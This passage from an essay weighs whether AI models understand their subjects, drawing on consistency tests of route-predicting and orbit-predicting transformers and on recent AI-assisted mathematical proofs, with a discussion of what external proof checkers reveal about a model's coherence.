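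Vafa and colleagues therefore used two consistency checks. The compression check takes two routes that have reached the same intersection and share a destination, and tests whether the model allows the same continuations after both. This tests invariance, because how a taxi reached an intersection doesn't affect where it can go next.

The distinction check takes two routes, s₁ and s₂, that have led to different situations. Let B be the set of continuations that are possible after s₁ but that become impossible after s₂ at their last step. The model's recall is

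|B ∩ (L(s₁) \ L(s₂))| / |B|,

where L(s) is the set of continuations the model allows after route s, meaning that it gives every step a probability above 1%. Recall is thus the share of the real differences between two situations that the model respects.

They also introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with the legal direction it rated least likely, while making sure the model could still reach the destination.

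| Model trained on | Compression score | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% chance of detour per step | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes, altered distances | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random wanderings | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The models trained on shortest routes were inconsistent, and they also had serious trouble with detours that a driver with a map would have handled by finding another way. The routes in the first model's training data averaged about 38 steps, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, roughly a third of routes would include one. Valid routes fell by a third, about what we would expect if nearly every route with a detour failed.

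The model trained on random walks is harder to interpret because it failed the compression check half the time but completed 93% of its routes when half of its choices were overruled. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that its routes implied, adding a false street only when a route could not be fitted to the real ones. The map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. When they added random errors to valid routes at the model's own error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors can't explain the distortion.

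The other two models' implied maps were also incoherent, but the model trained on random wanderings handled detours far better, so an incoherent map doesn't always make a model fragile. Telling different situations apart may have mattered more than recognising when two situations are the same, although three models are too few to be sure. The amount of training data probably wasn't the main reason, because the model trained with altered distances had ten times as many routes as the first model and did no better.

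These checks are open to criticism. A model that predicts shortest routes well gives almost no probability to legal but roundabout turns, so even a perfect predictor of those routes would have low recall. A detour also puts such a model in a situation it never met in training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a version of the test that doesn't require models to plan further ahead than they did in training, since poor planning could otherwise be mistaken for a faulty map. It also reports that networks with more layers did substantially better. The number of layers can't fully explain the original failures, because the model trained with altered distances already had 48, as many as the networks in the later study.

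Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in large language models, using puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. GPT-4 scored 0.21 on this test, called compression, and the best of the eight models scored 0.53.

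### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Mitchell and Krakauer describe the history of astronomy as a growth in understanding, from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses to Newton's theory of gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's theory. They trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of planetary positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

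They then trained it further to report the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model that relied on Newtonian mechanics to predict orbits should need few examples to learn this. Vafa and colleagues gave it 1% of the true forces for our own solar system, and its estimates of the rest were poor.

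In a larger test, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's estimates. It found a different formula in each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's law. One, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), didn't include distance. For comparison, the researchers applied a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. The program recovered Newton's law from that method's estimates in all five samples.

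Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the five samples were random draws from a single set of test systems and did not differ in any way that would lead the model to apply different laws. The program may just have fitted a different accidental pattern in each set of poor estimates. The comparison was also unequal, since the simple method had each planet's mass as an input, and mass can barely be inferred from a planet's path. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by giving the model two true forces from each test system. The poor result for our own solar system doesn't have this problem, because they had rescaled the forces so that mass made no difference.

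So the model had not learned Newton's law, but it may not have needed to. The simulated planets did not affect each other, so Kepler's laws were enough to predict their paths. Kepler described planetary motion accurately without Newton's law, and few people would say he understood nothing about the planets. But the model may have learned something cruder than Kepler's laws. After learning other simple quantities from small sets of examples, it sometimes gave very different values for planets with nearly the same mass, position and velocity.

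The same study found that models trained on Othello moves learned about as much of the board as they needed. When Vafa and colleagues trained them to reconstruct the board, the models often got discs wrong in ways that didn't change which moves were legal. This can be compatible with the evidence that researchers can read the whole board from Othello-GPT's activity, because a network can contain information that it doesn't rely on when it learns a new task. The transformer's earlier training still raised its accuracy at judging which colour had more discs from 75% to 96%.

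Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the true force at ten of them. The models mostly did badly at filling in the other 440 values, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. All three could presumably state Newton's law, so they seem not to have recognised that it applied.

### What a long proof shows

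The strongest evidence against a general lack of understanding comes from research mathematics. In December 2026, Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of 1984 predictions about class groups, which measure how far a number system departs from the rule that every number splits into primes in only one way. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), the proof concerns imaginary quadratic fields, the number systems formed by adding the square root of a negative number to the fractions. On average, each of their class groups has exactly two elements that return to the starting point when combined with themselves five times, as Cohen and Lenstra predicted.

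Cogentic, a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, found the 191-page proof under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), Cogentic also wrote out the main result in full in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the result passed the check.

A week earlier, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song had published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), which solves a problem that had been open for decades. Their algorithm finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network, in time proportional to the network's size and without random choices. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that month that the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely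 generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own work was to verify, simplify and clarify the result.

A proof fails if one essential step contradicts another. Much of mathematics involves replacing a question with an equivalent one that is easier to answer, so a system that could not treat equivalent questions alike could do little mathematics. If understanding is a grasp of connections, finding a long new proof is strong evidence of it, at least within that area of mathematics. A sceptic might suspect another shortcut, like the one BERT used. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would still make sense to speak of shortcuts if statistical patterns produced abilities equivalent to human understanding. That question is harder to avoid when the result is a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 42 years.

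However, the proof is evidence about a whole system, while most consistency checks test a model's unaided answers. Suppose a 191-page proof has 20 steps on each page, or 3,820 in all, and a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of writing the whole proof without a mistake is

0.999³⁸²⁰ ≈ 0.02.

If a checker catches every faulty step and the model tries again, the finished proof will have no mistakes, and the model will need about four extra attempts. Even a model that got half the steps right would need two attempts per step on average. A coherent finished proof is therefore weak evidence of how often the model contradicted itself along the way.

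But a checker can only reject false steps. It accepts true steps even if they don't help complete the proof, so the agents themselves had to choose intermediate results that would fit together at the end. If their suggestions had rarely been useful, no amount of checking would have produced a proof.

Pagano guided the agents in one case, and Khanna, Putterman and Song did the checking in the other, so the coherence of their paper is partly their own work. Human guidance isn't always necessary. 杨 (2026) reports in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* that in November Google posted six papers that Cogentic had produced from the problem statements alone, with no mathematician involved. One improved a theoretical limit, unchanged since 1992, on the time needed to factor large numbers.

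Mathematicians also depend on outside checks. They write down their arguments, reread them and ask colleagues to look for mistakes, and nobody concludes from this that they don't understand their subject. By the same standard, Cogentic's use of a checker shouldn't count against it. But any understanding we attribute to the system with its checks doesn't automatically extend to the same model when it answers a quick question without them.

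None of the consistency studies discussed so far tested the internal version of Gemini 4 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so it isn't yet clear whether the same model can prove such theorems and contradict itself on simple questions. If one does, its proofs would refute the claim that contradictions show a general lack of understanding, though it might still not understand the subjects on which it contradicts itself.

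A more direct test, similar to adding a detour to a route, would be to change one of a proof's assumptions and ask which steps still hold. Someone who understands the proof can usually work this out. Researchers could ask this of a model that had helped to find the proof, in several wordings and without a checker, and see whether its answers were correct and consistent.
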